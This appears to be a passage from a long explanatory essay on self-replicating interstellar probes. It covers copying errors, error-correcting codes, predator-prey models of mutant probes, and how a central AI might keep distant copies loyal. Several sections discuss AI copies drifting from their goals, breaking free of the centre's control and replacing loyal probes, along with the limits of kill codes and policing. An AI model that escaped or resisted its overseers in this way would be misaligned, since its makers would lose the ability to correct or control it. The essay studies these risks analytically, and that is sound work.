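In Hanson's model, colonists compete because they differ from the start or choose to differ. Self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local material, could also diverge by accident, because any copy may contain mistakes. An AI that spread through such probes might therefore lose control of them even if the first ones were identical. Scientists have argued about this since the early 1980s, mainly to explain why nobody has found an alien probe in the solar system.

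### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that our galaxy contains no other intelligent beings, because their probes would already be here and none are. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce themselves. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes the argument, a civilisation could send out probes that each study a new star system and build another probe there to go on to the next. Tipler estimated that such probes would explore the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

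Critics answered Tipler in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters in the March 1982 issue of Physics Today. The astronomer Frank Drake thought no society would pay for results that would take 100,000 years to arrive. A probe that reported back within about a century would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and he calculated that launching it would take as much energy as the United States produces in 100 years. Tipler replied that he had proposed a much slower probe, moving at 30 kilometres per second and costing between $3 billion and $30 billion. At that speed, the trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 42,000 years.

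The physicist Gregory Benford raised the problem of control in the same collection. He wrote that the machines would mutate because "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction", and that cosmic rays would steadily alter them during the journey. A changed probe might compete with its makers for raw materials, or return to destroy life on their planet. Benford expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (100 parsecs is 326 light-years).

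According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that unchecked probes would by now have consumed a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials. Repeated doubling makes this plausible. If a 1,000-tonne probe and its copies doubled in number every 500 years, they would outweigh the Earth after 63 doublings, or about 31,500 years. Sagan and Newman concluded that every civilisation able to build such probes would see that doing so was suicidal and would hold back.

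Their explanation has to hold for every civilisation that ever had the technology because, on Tipler's argument, a single civilisation that sent working probes would be enough to fill the galaxy. But if probes always mutated, his conclusion would be less secure, since the descendants of a working probe might break down long before they reached us. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a machine that copies itself must eventually change.

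### What a probe passes on

At each new star, a probe has to reproduce its blueprint, software, goals and machinery. The blueprint describes every part and how to make it, the software runs the mines, the factory and the flight, and the goals determine what the probe does with these abilities. The makers might write the goals as explicit instructions or train them into the parameters of a neural network. The blueprint, software and goals are stored data, which a probe can copy bit by bit and compare with the original. It has to build the machinery, including drills, furnaces and robot arms, from ore.

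Offspring inherit any uncorrected change to the data. They usually don't inherit wear in the parent's machinery, because they get new parts made to the original specification. But some mechanical faults can be inherited. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Chris Phoenix's warning that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same error, even though the blueprint is unchanged. Yudkowsky, whom they also quote, compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA.

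Inherited errors lead to evolution only if the altered machines still work well enough to reproduce. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) gives computer viruses as an apparent example of something that copies itself but cannot evolve. Yudkowsky argued that living things tolerate small changes because they arose through small changes, while a small random change to an engineer's design would probably break it. He regarded this brittleness as a safeguard and suggested that designers check whether any likely error would produce a different machine that still worked.

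Freitas and Merkle describe a further safeguard, a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the whole blueprint. Before building a copy, the probe recalculates the checksum, and if the result does not match the stored number, it stops or even destroys itself. A 64-bit checksum would miss a random change about once in 2<sup>64</sup> cases (a probability of about 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>). The checksum does not detect construction errors, such as a misbuilt arm.

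### Kowald's error catastrophe

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that probes would break down through faults in their machinery. His model is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome may help to build a faultier one. Biologists in the 1960s and 1970s worked out that if ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a steady level, but that below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses. This collapse is called an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above the critical accuracy.

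Kowald applies this to probes with a simple model. After n generations, the quality of a probe's machinery is

S(n) = q<sup>n</sup>

where q, a number below 1, is the share of quality that survives each copying. Poorer machinery works more slowly, so the time needed to build the next probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S<sub>d</sub>)

where k sets the overall speed and S<sub>d</sub> is the quality at which production stops completely. Kowald assumes that 5% of quality is lost in each generation (q = 0.95), that production stops at 10% of the original quality, and that the first copy takes 500 years. Stars are five light-years apart, and the probes fly between them in 500 years.

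In this model the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. By the 40th generation, a probe needs almost 15,000 years to build its successor. Production fails after about 45 generations, so no probe gets farther than 225 light-years from home. If the machinery did not deteriorate, the probes would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

The limit depends heavily on q, because production stops after ln S<sub>d</sub> / ln q generations. Cutting the loss from 5% to 1% would extend the range to about 1,150 light-years. Crossing the galaxy in five-light-year steps would take 20,000 generations, so the probes could lose no more than about 0.012% of their quality in each.

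The equations assume the catastrophe, since any q below 1 leads to breakdown eventually. A slightly different model allows for both of the outcomes that biologists found. Suppose that each generation adds a new error a to the machinery and inherits a multiple b of its parent's error e:

e<sub>next</sub> = a + b × e

Each generation's error can be modelled as a new error, a, plus b times the previous generation's error. If b is below 1, the error settles at a / (1 − b), which is 2% when a is 1% and b is 0.5. If a is still 1% but b is 1.1, because inaccurate machines build even less accurate ones, the error passes 100% by the 26th generation.

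Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe on the safe side but argues that they would have no reason to, assuming that they have finite lives and finite resources. Greater accuracy means rejecting more parts, adding inspection machines and building more slowly. The long-lived animals he lists reach 100 to 200 years, and he sets a generous upper limit of a few thousand years for intelligent beings. Even perfect probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away, so no maker would live to see the result. Kowald therefore expects the makers to choose faster probes that fail after enough generations to explore the neighbourhood.

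An AI without a fixed lifespan would not fit the first assumption. If it expected to last for millions of years, it would have good reason to accept slower copying in exchange for probes that kept working. The argument also shares a weakness with Sagan and Newman's, in that it must hold for every maker. If makers chose different accuracies, the less accurate probes would die out near home and only the most accurate would reach the distant stars.

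Less accurate machines can also, in principle, make more accurate ones. Engineers can make three metal plates flat by rubbing them against each other in turn, without a flat plate to copy. A probe could use a wavelength of light emitted by a particular atom as its standard of length, since that is the same at every star. Such methods would reduce b, though the probe would also have to build the measuring instruments.

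### Ellery's case for error-correcting codes

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is developing a self-replicating machine to work on the Moon. He thinks the danger of mutation is avoidable, so he rejects Sagan and Newman's reason for not building self-replicating probes. In *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (2024), he argues that the redundant data in error-correcting codes can prevent mutation "to any arbitrary degree". Living cells must repair DNA physically, which takes energy, but a computer repairs its memory by flipping bits. Spacecraft already use error-correcting codes to protect memory from radiation, and Voyager uses them to protect its transmissions.

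The simplest code stores several copies of everything and takes a majority vote on each bit. Consider a blueprint of 10<sup>12</sup> bits (125 gigabytes) and suppose that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong after each copying, independently of all the others. A probe with one stored copy would pass on about a million errors. With n copies, where n is odd, the vote goes wrong only if more than half the copies are wrong at the same place. The chance of that is approximately

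C(n, m) × p<sup>m</sup>, with m = (n + 1) / 2

where p is the error chance for one stored bit and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m copies out of n. For five copies, at least three must be wrong. There are ten ways to choose three, so the chance is 10 × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>−17</sup> per bit. Multiplying by 10<sup>12</sup> bits gives one flawed blueprint in 100,000.

The table extends this to 10<sup>11</sup> probes, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, each made by a single copying. The last two rows are for the Golay code, a more efficient method that Ellery gives as an example.

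| Method | Bits stored per bit of blueprint | Chance of a flaw per blueprint | Flawed blueprints among 10<sup>11</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | certain | all |
| Three copies | 3 | 95% | 95 billion |
| Five copies | 5 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 million |
| Seven copies | 7 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 3.5 |
| Nine copies | 9 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 0.000013 |
| Golay code, 23-bit blocks | 1.9 | 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 74 |
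| Golay code, 24-bit blocks | 2 | 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> undetected | 0.0004 undetected |

With nine copies, the chance that even one of the 10<sup>11</sup> copyings introduces a flaw is about one in 80,000.

The Golay code stores 12 bits of data in a block of 23. Of the 2<sup>23</sup> possible blocks, 2<sup>12</sup> are valid. Each valid block has 2,048 blocks within three changed bits, counting itself (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771), and 2<sup>12</sup> × 2,048 is exactly 2<sup>23</sup>. Every possible block is therefore within three changes of exactly one valid block, so the computer can repair up to three errors per block. A 24th bit lets it detect a fourth error but not repair it. About 90 of the 10<sup>11</sup> blueprints would contain a block with four errors, and their parents could copy them again.

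Better codes need much less storage. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a code can make errors as rare as desired if its redundancy exceeds a certain minimum. With an error chance of one in a million per bit, the minimum for this blueprint is about 21 million extra bits, or 0.002% of its length. Ellery cites the equivalent result for radio links, where the energy per bit must exceed about 0.69 times the noise. Practical codes come close to these limits.

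Codes also prevent a different kind of breakdown, in which errors accumulate in the blueprint faster than selection can remove them. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many errors a self-copying system can tolerate. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), the maximum error rate per unit is

μ<sub>max</sub> = ln s / ν

where s is the reproductive advantage of working copies over flawed ones, and ν is the length of the blueprint. If working probes reproduced ten times as fast as flawed ones, the limit for 10<sup>12</sup> bits would be 2.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per bit. An unprotected blueprint exceeds that limit more than 400,000 times over. Three copies would be slightly too few, and five would be ample. However, staying below Eigen's limit only stops the population from degenerating into junk. It would not stop a rare mutant that worked well and reproduced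 faster, which was the danger that worried Benford.

### How many generations?

In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery argues that copying errors would have few chances to accumulate because the probes would need few generations. He calculates that 24 generations are enough to produce 424 billion probes if every probe builds two more in each generation and keeps building. He thinks this also makes a population of mutant predators unlikely.

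But 24 generations of short flights would not reach enough stars for 424 billion probes. Ellery's first flights last 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each covers ten light-years, and 24 of them reach at most 240 light-years from home. At the density he gives for stars near the Sun, a sphere of that radius contains about 230,000 stars. Reaching the far side of the galaxy would take 10,000 such flights, or 24 flights averaging more than 4,000 light-years. Ellery says the spread would slow as nearby stars filled up, and allows about a million years for it, but he still counts only 24 generations.

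The extra generations hardly affect the number of new flaws in the blueprint, which depends on the total number of copies the probes make. That total remains 10<sup>11</sup> if each star gets one probe. The extra generations matter more for machinery that deteriorates a little with every copying, because 10,000 generations allow far more deterioration than 24.

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) suggests limiting how many times a probe can copy itself, much as many human cells stop dividing after a certain number of divisions. Error-correcting codes could protect the limit, and he suggests extra protection for critical instructions such as the number of offspring. If the makers set the limit at 24 generations and the flights stayed short, the probes would stop a few hundred light-years from home, about where Kowald's probes break down.

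### When the copies fail together

The nine-copy result depends on errors being independent. Suppose that once in a billion copyings, a single fault changes the same bit in most of the stored copies, perhaps because radiation hit adjacent memory chips. Among 10<sup>11</sup> probes this would produce 100 flawed blueprints, and adding more copies would not reduce that number unless it also made such a fault less likely. Engineers can make shared faults rarer by storing the copies in different places and on different materials. They can also scatter neighbouring bits among separate blocks, which Ellery calls interleaving, so that a burst of damage changes only one or two bits in each block.

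Voting among the nine copies would not catch a mistake in the original blueprint, because all nine would contain it. Testing might also miss it, as it missed the timing error in Remote Agent. If a flawed blueprint passes the vote, the offspring store the flaw in all nine of their copies, and their error-correcting codes then preserve it along with the rest of the blueprint.

Long flights raise the error rate, and voting is very sensitive to it. If the chance of a wrong bit rose from one in a million to one in 10,000, nine copies would leave about 126,000 flawed blueprints instead of 0.000013. A probe can avoid this by comparing and repairing its copies during the flight, but its memory circuits would have to stay powered and working for the whole voyage. Ten evenly spaced repairs would make a failed vote 10,000 times less likely than a single repair at the end, because fewer errors would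 accumulate between votes.

The hardware that counts the votes can also fail. If all data passed through one circuit that got a bit wrong once in 10<sup>20</sup> operations, it would put a new flaw in about 1,000 of the 10<sup>11</sup> blueprints, even if the stored copies were perfect. A better design would use a separate circuit to write each of the nine copies. A fault in one circuit would then spoil only one copy, and the next vote would correct it. But a probe also has to build these circuits for its offspring. If a manufacturing fault made the offspring count only five copies, they would appear to work normally, but each of their blueprints would have a one-in-100,000 chance of a new flaw. Their descendants could inherit the faulty circuits as well as the flawed blueprints.

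Ellery's answer to Kowald does not address deterioration of the probe's machinery. He describes Kowald's catastrophe as an accumulation of mutations and replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as necessary. But Kowald had said that the deterioration occurs "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. A perfect blueprint does help, because the probe can measure each finished part against it. Whether this keeps b below 1 depends on how accurately the probe can measure parts and how many bad ones it can discard, and nobody has measured either for a machine that copies itself.

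A probe could also avoid relying on its own copy of the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle discuss machines that receive instructions from outside instead of carrying them. At interstellar distances this would be too slow for daily work, but signal delay does not matter when the message never changes. A probe could compare its blueprint with one that an older colony transmitted decades earlier. Sending 10<sup>12</sup> bits at 1,000 bits per second would take about 32 years, which is short compared with Kowald's 500 years for building a probe. Ellery also suggests upgrading probes by transmission, but a faulty or hostile transmission could then change every probe that accepted it.

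### Could a probe copy itself at all?

These calculations assume that a probe can turn an asteroid into another probe. Marinko (2026) questions this in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, and thinks the manufacturing is harder than the navigation or the AI. On Earth, separating useful metals from rock relies on gravity, water and air. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might work instead, but nobody has demonstrated either in near-weightlessness on an industrial scale, and both work poorly on fine, clinging dust. Smelting needs a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a hot furnace.

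Marinko is particularly doubtful about "closure", the share of its own parts that a machine can make. A 1980 NASA study assumed 90–96%, with the rest coming from home. He says the missing few percent are the hardest to make, including computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and electrical insulation. Nearly all insulation on Earth is plastic, which relies on oil for its production. Glass and ceramic substitutes exist but are brittle and need different manufacturing methods. Even a probe that could make everything would have to arrive in working order after tens of thousands of years, and engineers have no experience of machines operating in space for much more than 50 years.

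Readers offered partial solutions. Some asteroids consist largely of metallic nickel and iron, which could make smelting easier, and others contain a few percent of organic material. One reader reported that a chemist who had worked on furnace linings for space thought the problem could be solved within a decade or two. These suggestions fall well short of the detailed process plan Marinko had asked for.

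Ellery's own design uses vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, instead of computer chips. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben describe a 3D printer that would make electric motors and electronic circuits from lunar rock. At the time, the motors were nearly complete, but the team had not yet printed a working vacuum tube. The machine's memory would consist of small magnetic rings threaded with wires, and each ring would store one bit.

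Redundancy would add a lot of mass with this kind of memory. If each ring weighed a tenth of a milligram, one copy of a 10<sup>12</sup>-bit blueprint would weigh 100 tonnes. Nine copies would weigh 900 tonnes, twice the mass of the 450-tonne factory that the engineer Robert Freitas proposed as a probe's payload in 1980. The 24-bit Golay code would reduce the total to 200 tonnes, and a more efficient code to little more than 100. A much smaller blueprint might be enough, but nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a machine that can build itself.

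Incomplete closure, meaning that a probe cannot make all of its own parts, could help a centre limit its probes. A probe that carried 100 chips from home and used ten in each copy could build no more than ten copies, whatever happened to its software. Ellery and Eiben propose a similar control for their lunar machines, which would need salt from Earth to keep reproducing. They note that this would not work on Mars, where salt is available, and a probe at another star would probably find salt too.

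### Changes that codes preserve

Error-correcting codes can detect that stored data differs from what the probe saved earlier, but they cannot determine whether the data should have changed. If a probe learns a better way to smelt an unfamiliar ore and saves it, the codes will protect the new version, along with any change the same learning made to the probe's goals.

Ellery proposes to prevent this by storing the probe's neural networks in read-only form, so that they cannot learn. But he also says in the same paper that a probe must adapt to different star systems, which implies a capacity to learn or evolve. Ellery and Eiben ran into a small version of this problem in their own hardware. Printed circuits vary slightly, so each needs its settings adjusted after manufacture, but allowing those adjustments weakens the ban on learning.

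Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, accepts that a probe needs a capable AI and that its makers must restrict that AI to prevent harm. A checksum can enforce the restriction only on parts that never change. The makers must therefore work out which parts of the probe may learn and whether the fixed parts can control them. Keeping an AI's goals fixed across star systems poses the same difficulty, even if every copy is perfect.

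## Mutant probes that prey on other probes

If a probe's safeguards fail even once, the result could be a mutant that works well enough to keep copying itself. Several astronomers and physicists have worked out what would happen if its descendants used other probes as raw material. Like Tipler and his critics, they wanted to explain the absence of alien probes, so they asked how many probes would remain. A centre that wants to stay in charge also needs to know which ones remain.

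### Why a probe might eat another probe

The idea comes from Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, a review of the scientific search for life beyond Earth. They criticised writers on galactic colonisation for relying too much on exponential growth and ignoring ecology. Probes that evolve might come to prey on one another and form a food chain, which would slow their growth in numbers and their spread. Chyba and Hand credited the biologist Stephen Palumbi with the point about predation. They made no calculation, and doubted that anyone could choose the numbers for one with confidence.

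They did not say why a probe would attack another probe when it could mine an asteroid. Shortage of material is an unlikely reason, since Ellery points out that a star system holds far more than a probe needs to copy itself. But a finished probe contains refined material and finished parts, including the chips, bearings and insulation that Marinko considers hardest to make.

Probes would gain the most from preying on each other if they depended on chips from home, because a probe that had used up its supply could build another copy only by taking chips from another probe. Limiting the chip supply to stop runaway copying would therefore favor mutants that took chips from other probes.

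### Why predator and prey numbers rise and fall

Ecologists describe hunters and hunted with the Lotka–Volterra equations. If x is the number of ordinary probes and y the number of predators, the equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

where dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which the two numbers change. Each term stands for one process:

- αx is the growth of the ordinary probes, which copy themselves at a rate α.
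- βxy is the loss of ordinary probes to predators. Twice as many of either kind means twice as many meetings, so the loss depends on x times y.
- δxy is the number of new predators built from captured probes.
- γy is the loss of predators that break down or run out of parts.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, illustrate the result with α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, in arbitrary units of time. Ordinary probes then hold steady when there are α/β = 2 predators, and predators hold steady when there are γ/δ = 2 ordinary probes. (The unit could be a thousand probes or a million.)

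If there are three ordinary probes and three predators at the start, the predators eat ordinary probes faster than those probes can copy themselves, so the ordinary probes decline while the predators multiply. Once fewer than two ordinary probes are left, the predators start to die off. Once fewer than two predators are left, the ordinary probes recover, the predators then multiply again, and the cycle repeats. In these equations, the number of ordinary probes swings between about 0.5 and 4.9, and the number of predators between about 1.2 and 3.1.

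Over a full cycle, the average numbers equal the steady ones, two of each. Doubling the rate at which ordinary probes copy themselves would therefore double the average number of predators but leave the average number of ordinary probes unchanged, so a centre could not overcome the predators by building probes that copy themselves faster.

Ellery uses the cycles to argue that predators would not wipe out their prey, so predators would not explain the absence of probes. Small cycles last 2π/√(αγ). If ordinary probes multiplied at a rate α of one per thousand years and predators died off at a rate γ one-fifth as high, a cycle would take about 14,000 years.

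The recovery is less certain than it looks, because the equations allow fractions of a probe. If the model starts with 300 of each kind instead of three, the ordinary probes fall to about 10<sup>−375</sup> of a single probe before recovering, whereas a real population would have died out. Ecologists call this the "attofox" problem, after a model whose foxes recovered from a billionth of a billionth of a fox. A star system that had lost its ordinary probes could get them back only from another star, so recovery depends on how probes travel.

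### Wiley's expanding front

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that the predators would arrive too late. Predators on Earth can catch and limit their prey because animals stop to sleep and eat, and do not spend their lives fleeing from one point. Probes would leave home in every direction at full speed, copy themselves as quickly as possible at each star, and send the copies farther out. A predator could attack only at a star, because chasing a probe through interstellar space at a tenth of the speed of light would be impractical.

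Wiley compares the expansion to bacteria spreading across a dish. The ordinary probes fill a growing disc centred on home, and the predators fill a second disc centred on where the mutation happened. The second disc started later, so it is always smaller.

He estimates that probes flying at a tenth of the speed of light, with stops about as long as their flights, would advance at about 0.05 of the speed of light. If a mutant appears on the eastern side of the front in year 20,000, when the front is 1,000 light-years from home, its descendants spread at the same speed and reach the home star in year 40,000. By then the western front is 2,000 light-years beyond the home star, and the predators never close that gap.

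The predators eventually take over nearly all of the explored area. If the galaxy is treated as flat, their disc covers 25% of that area in year 40,000, 81% in year 200,000 and 96% after a million years. The ordinary probes survive in a thinning band on the far side.

Wiley concedes that a galaxy, unlike an endless plane, has an edge, so predators would eventually destroy all the ordinary probes if they always won and the ordinary probes could not defend themselves. Before that, the predators might cast a "shadow", a region that ordinary probes never reach because predators are in the way. Enough separate mutations on different sides of home could enclose the ordinary probes completely, though Wiley thinks so many mutations very unlikely. He adds that several civilisations, even if each were enclosed, could together fill the galaxy. We should then still see probes, so predators would not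 explain their absence. But this would not help a centre whose own probes were enclosed.

In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) accept that predators would struggle to catch the front, but point out that probes which stay behind to watch explored stars would be exposed. A centre would probably want such probes, since they are the ones that could keep sending reports or make contact with other species.

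The geometry depends on the predators being no faster than their prey. Wiley argues that predators that saved time by copying themselves less often could overtake the front in only one direction, because there would be too few of them to cover the rest. But predators might save time without having fewer offspring, by using finished parts stolen from their prey. In the example, ordinary probes could make ten-light-year flights lasting 100 years and stop for 100 years to mine, smelt and build. If predators needed to stop for only 50 years, they would advance at 0.067 of the speed of light. They would catch the western front in year 140,000, when it was 7,000 light-years from home, long before it could have crossed the galaxy. The outcome therefore depends crucially on how much time stolen parts would save, which nobody has estimated.

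### Forgan's network of stars

In *Predator-prey behaviour in self-replicating interstellar probes* (2019), the astronomer Duncan Forgan applied Lotka–Volterra equations to predator and prey probes moving between stars in the Galactic Habitable Zone, the part of the Milky Way where astronomers think life is most likely to arise. Ellery describes the zone as a ring about 23,000 to 29,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre, containing some 12 billion stars.

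According to Chen and colleagues, Forgan connected the stars with minimal spanning trees, networks that link every star with the shortest possible total length and no loops. Each star had its own populations of predators and prey, and both could move along the links. He also limited the number of probes a system could support.

That limit damps the cycles, which continue for ever in the basic equations. If a star can support only K ordinary probes, each boom ends sooner and feeds fewer predators, so the next crash is milder. With the rates above and K = 10, a single system would settle at two ordinary probes and 1.6 predators. If K were below two, the predators would starve and the ordinary probes would fill the system. Star systems with few resources might therefore be refuges for ordinary probes, if few predators arrived from elsewhere.

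Forgan found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of ordinary probes remained. Some showed the classic predator-prey cycles, but these depended sensitively on the rates he chose. More often the numbers levelled off, both at individual stars and across the network, and ordinary probes sometimes outnumbered predators. He concluded that predation would not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we have seen none.

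### Mutants that can still mine

Chen and colleagues think the basic equations are badly wrong in making predator probes depend on prey to survive. Foxes starve without rabbits because they cannot eat grass, but a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids.

They begin with how a predator could arise. Sensible engineers would build each probe to recognise others as "self" and leave them alone, even if copying errors had altered them slightly. A probe becomes a predator when a mutation breaks this recognition, so that it treats other probes as ore. Such a fault need not affect mining. Chen and colleagues therefore write

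dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

A is the rate at which predators build copies from raw material. B is the rate at which ordinary probes turn into predators, and should be much smaller than the other rates. In the main example, A is 0.95, B is 0.01, and the other rates are the same as before.

With 300 of each at the start, the ordinary probes die out. Predators gain 0.95 from mining and lose 0.2 to breakdowns, so their numbers grow at a rate of at least 0.75 even when they have no probes to eat. In the basic equations, a shortage of prey starves the predators, which lets the prey recover. Here the predators keep multiplying, and once there are more than about two of them, the ordinary probes can only decline. The ordinary probes disappear even without a steady supply of mutants, when B is zero and a single mutation started the process.

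The total number of probes keeps growing exponentially, nearly as fast as it would without mutation. Chen and colleagues conclude that predators explain the absence of probes even less well than Forgan found.

Things turn out differently if the predators lose more to breakdowns than they gain from mining, so that γ is greater than A. The two kinds then tend towards

x = (α − B)(γ − A) / (Bβ + δ(α − B)) and y = (α − B) / β

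The table shows results for several values of A and γ, with the other rates unchanged. The first and last rows use values from Chen and colleagues' examples.

| Predators | A | γ | Ordinary probes in the long run | Predators in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine well and rarely break down | 0.95 | 0.2 | none | grow without limit |
| Cannot mine, rarely break down | 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Mine well but often break down | 0.95 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
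| Cannot mine, break down almost at once | 0 | 5,000 | 47,600 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues also advise engineers against adding a "kill code", a safeguard that would stop a probe from mining, or shut it down, when its sense of self had changed too much. Tying mining to self-recognition might make it more likely that one mutation would damage both, producing predators that could eat only ordinary probes. Growth would then stop being exponential. They prefer to keep the functions separate, because any predators that arose would probably still be able to mine, and would replace the originals and continue to spread.

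Their advice assumes that the purpose of a probe is to spread. A centre that wanted its own probes to survive would want the opposite, since in the table the originals die out only where the predators can live without them. A kill code need not work instantly, as long as it makes mutants break down faster than they can build replacements from ore, as in the third row. Whether it is worth having depends on how much it raises the chance of a predator arising, which Chen and colleagues do not estimate.

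### Survival without control

Someone searching for alien machines would be equally interested in a mutant and an original. For the centre, though, every predator is a machine it built, or a descendant of one, that now works against it. In Forgan's results, a galaxy with equal numbers of both kinds counts as a success for the probes, although half of them no longer obey the centre. In Chen and colleagues' main example, which is more extreme, the expansion continues at nearly full speed, but none of the probes taking part belong to the centre.

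The prey probes could also thrive without staying loyal. In these equations, x includes every probe that does not eat other probes, even if its goals have changed in other ways.

Wiley's geometry also implies that the centre may lose the territory closest to it. In the example, predators reach the home star while ordinary probes are still moving outward on the western side. The probes at the front would keep the shared goal, but there might soon be no one at the home star to give them orders.

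A radio signal from the mutation, 1,000 light-years away, would reach the centre in year 21,000, and the predators would not arrive until year 40,000, so the centre would have 19,000 years to prepare. It would be much less able to stop the outbreak. An order sent back at once would arrive in year 22,000, when the predators had already spread 100 light-years, a region containing about 17,000 stars at the density Ellery gives. A probe ten light-years from the first mutant could hear of it in ten years, about 190 years before the mutant's offspring arrived. Any containment would have to come from nearby probes acting without the centre's permission.

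The centre might instead try a remedy that does not require telling the two kinds apart, such as giving every probe a small random chance of self-destruction, which mutants would inherit. In the basic equations, destroying both kinds at a rate of 0.1 would raise the average number of ordinary probes from 2 to 3 and lower the average number of predators from 2 to 1.8, because predators would lose both their own members and their food. Insecticides can fail for a similar reason, when they kill the insects that eat the pests. But if predators can mine, as in Chen and colleagues' main example, the rate would have to exceed 0.75 to stop them from growing, and a rate of 0.99 would destroy the ordinary probes too. The remedy also fails if the mutation disables self-destruction.

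### Police, allies and disarmament

All these equations treat probes like animals with fixed habits that meet at random, sometimes get eaten, and never learn from these encounters. Chen and colleagues list some possibilities this omits. Makers who expected rivals might build probes that could evade or fight them, or make contact and cooperate. Probes from different civilisations might also treat each other as raw material, and further mutations could produce many kinds of probe with complicated relations.

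Wiley thinks the probes' intelligence would prevent the problem. He argues that an advanced probe should be at least as clever as a person and would easily notice that one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. He proposes that if we cannot imagine a disaster happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, we should not expect it to happen to intelligent probes.

The test is less reassuring than he suggests. Human expeditions have split and fought without any copying errors. A parent probe can judge its offspring only by its own standards, so inspection at birth would catch a fault that arose in the copying but might miss one that had already altered the parent. A mutant could also be as clever as the probes looking for it.

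Police probes could themselves become predators. To stop a mutant, a police probe must be able to find another probe, overpower it and take it apart, as a predator does. The two differ only in which probes they attack. On Chen and colleagues' account, a predator is a probe that has stopped recognising its own kind, so that single fault would turn a police probe into a predator. A probe that could only mine would also need to gain several new abilities. Disarming every probe would remove this risk but leave them all defenceless against the first mutant that learned to hunt, and Wiley concedes that predators win under that condition.

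The neighbours would also have to agree on which probe is the mutant. Nicholson and Forgan's simulation avoids this difficulty by giving every probe perfect and immediate knowledge of where all the others had been and were going, which they noted was unrealistic because it ignored the time signals take. Policing probes with that knowledge could surround a mutant at once, but real ones would be working from reports that were decades or centuries old, some of them perhaps sent by mutants.

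Clever predators might not fight. If most star systems hold far more ore than a probe needs, attacking an armed neighbour would often not be worth the risk, and the two sides could divide the stars between them. The ordinary probes would be spared, but the centre would lose part of its territory to machines that no longer took its orders.

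## Keeping an AI's goals fixed across star systems

A central AI that cannot police its distant parts in time has to rely on their loyalty. Bostrom suggested that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could keep a singleton stable forever by preventing internal challenges. Over interstellar distances, this works only if the watchers live in the colony and act on their own judgement, so the colony's loyalty depends on theirs.

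The most detailed proposal for keeping such AIs loyal is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who also wrote the reply to Hanson about patient colonists. They describe an institution run by AIs that pursues the same goals for millions or trillions of years. Its goals could be to honour a particular religion, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but do not claim that anyone is likely to build it. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that its builders have enough time to make it pursue the goals they intend.

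### Storing a goal as a mind

Written instructions don't cover every situation, and their writers may no longer be around to explain them. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible, for example, what they would think of a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose instead storing a goal as one or more minds that can answer questions about it. A stored mind could be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that has discussed the goal at length with the institution's founders and worked through many unusual cases. Error-correcting codes would keep the stored mind unchanged, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

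The AIs that do the institution's work must also keep learning. If each one kept its goal in a separate file that its other thinking could not alter, the makers could protect the file and let everything else change. But human values seem to be spread among many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI's values are like this, learning could change them, and error-correcting codes would not prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues think such drift might be exceptionally rare but can't be confident of that, so much of their scheme aims to keep the institution steady even if some of its AIs drift.

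### Judges, resets and loyalty tests

When the instructions do not settle a case, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind to judge it. The copy has the mind's original values and learns only the facts it needs for that case.

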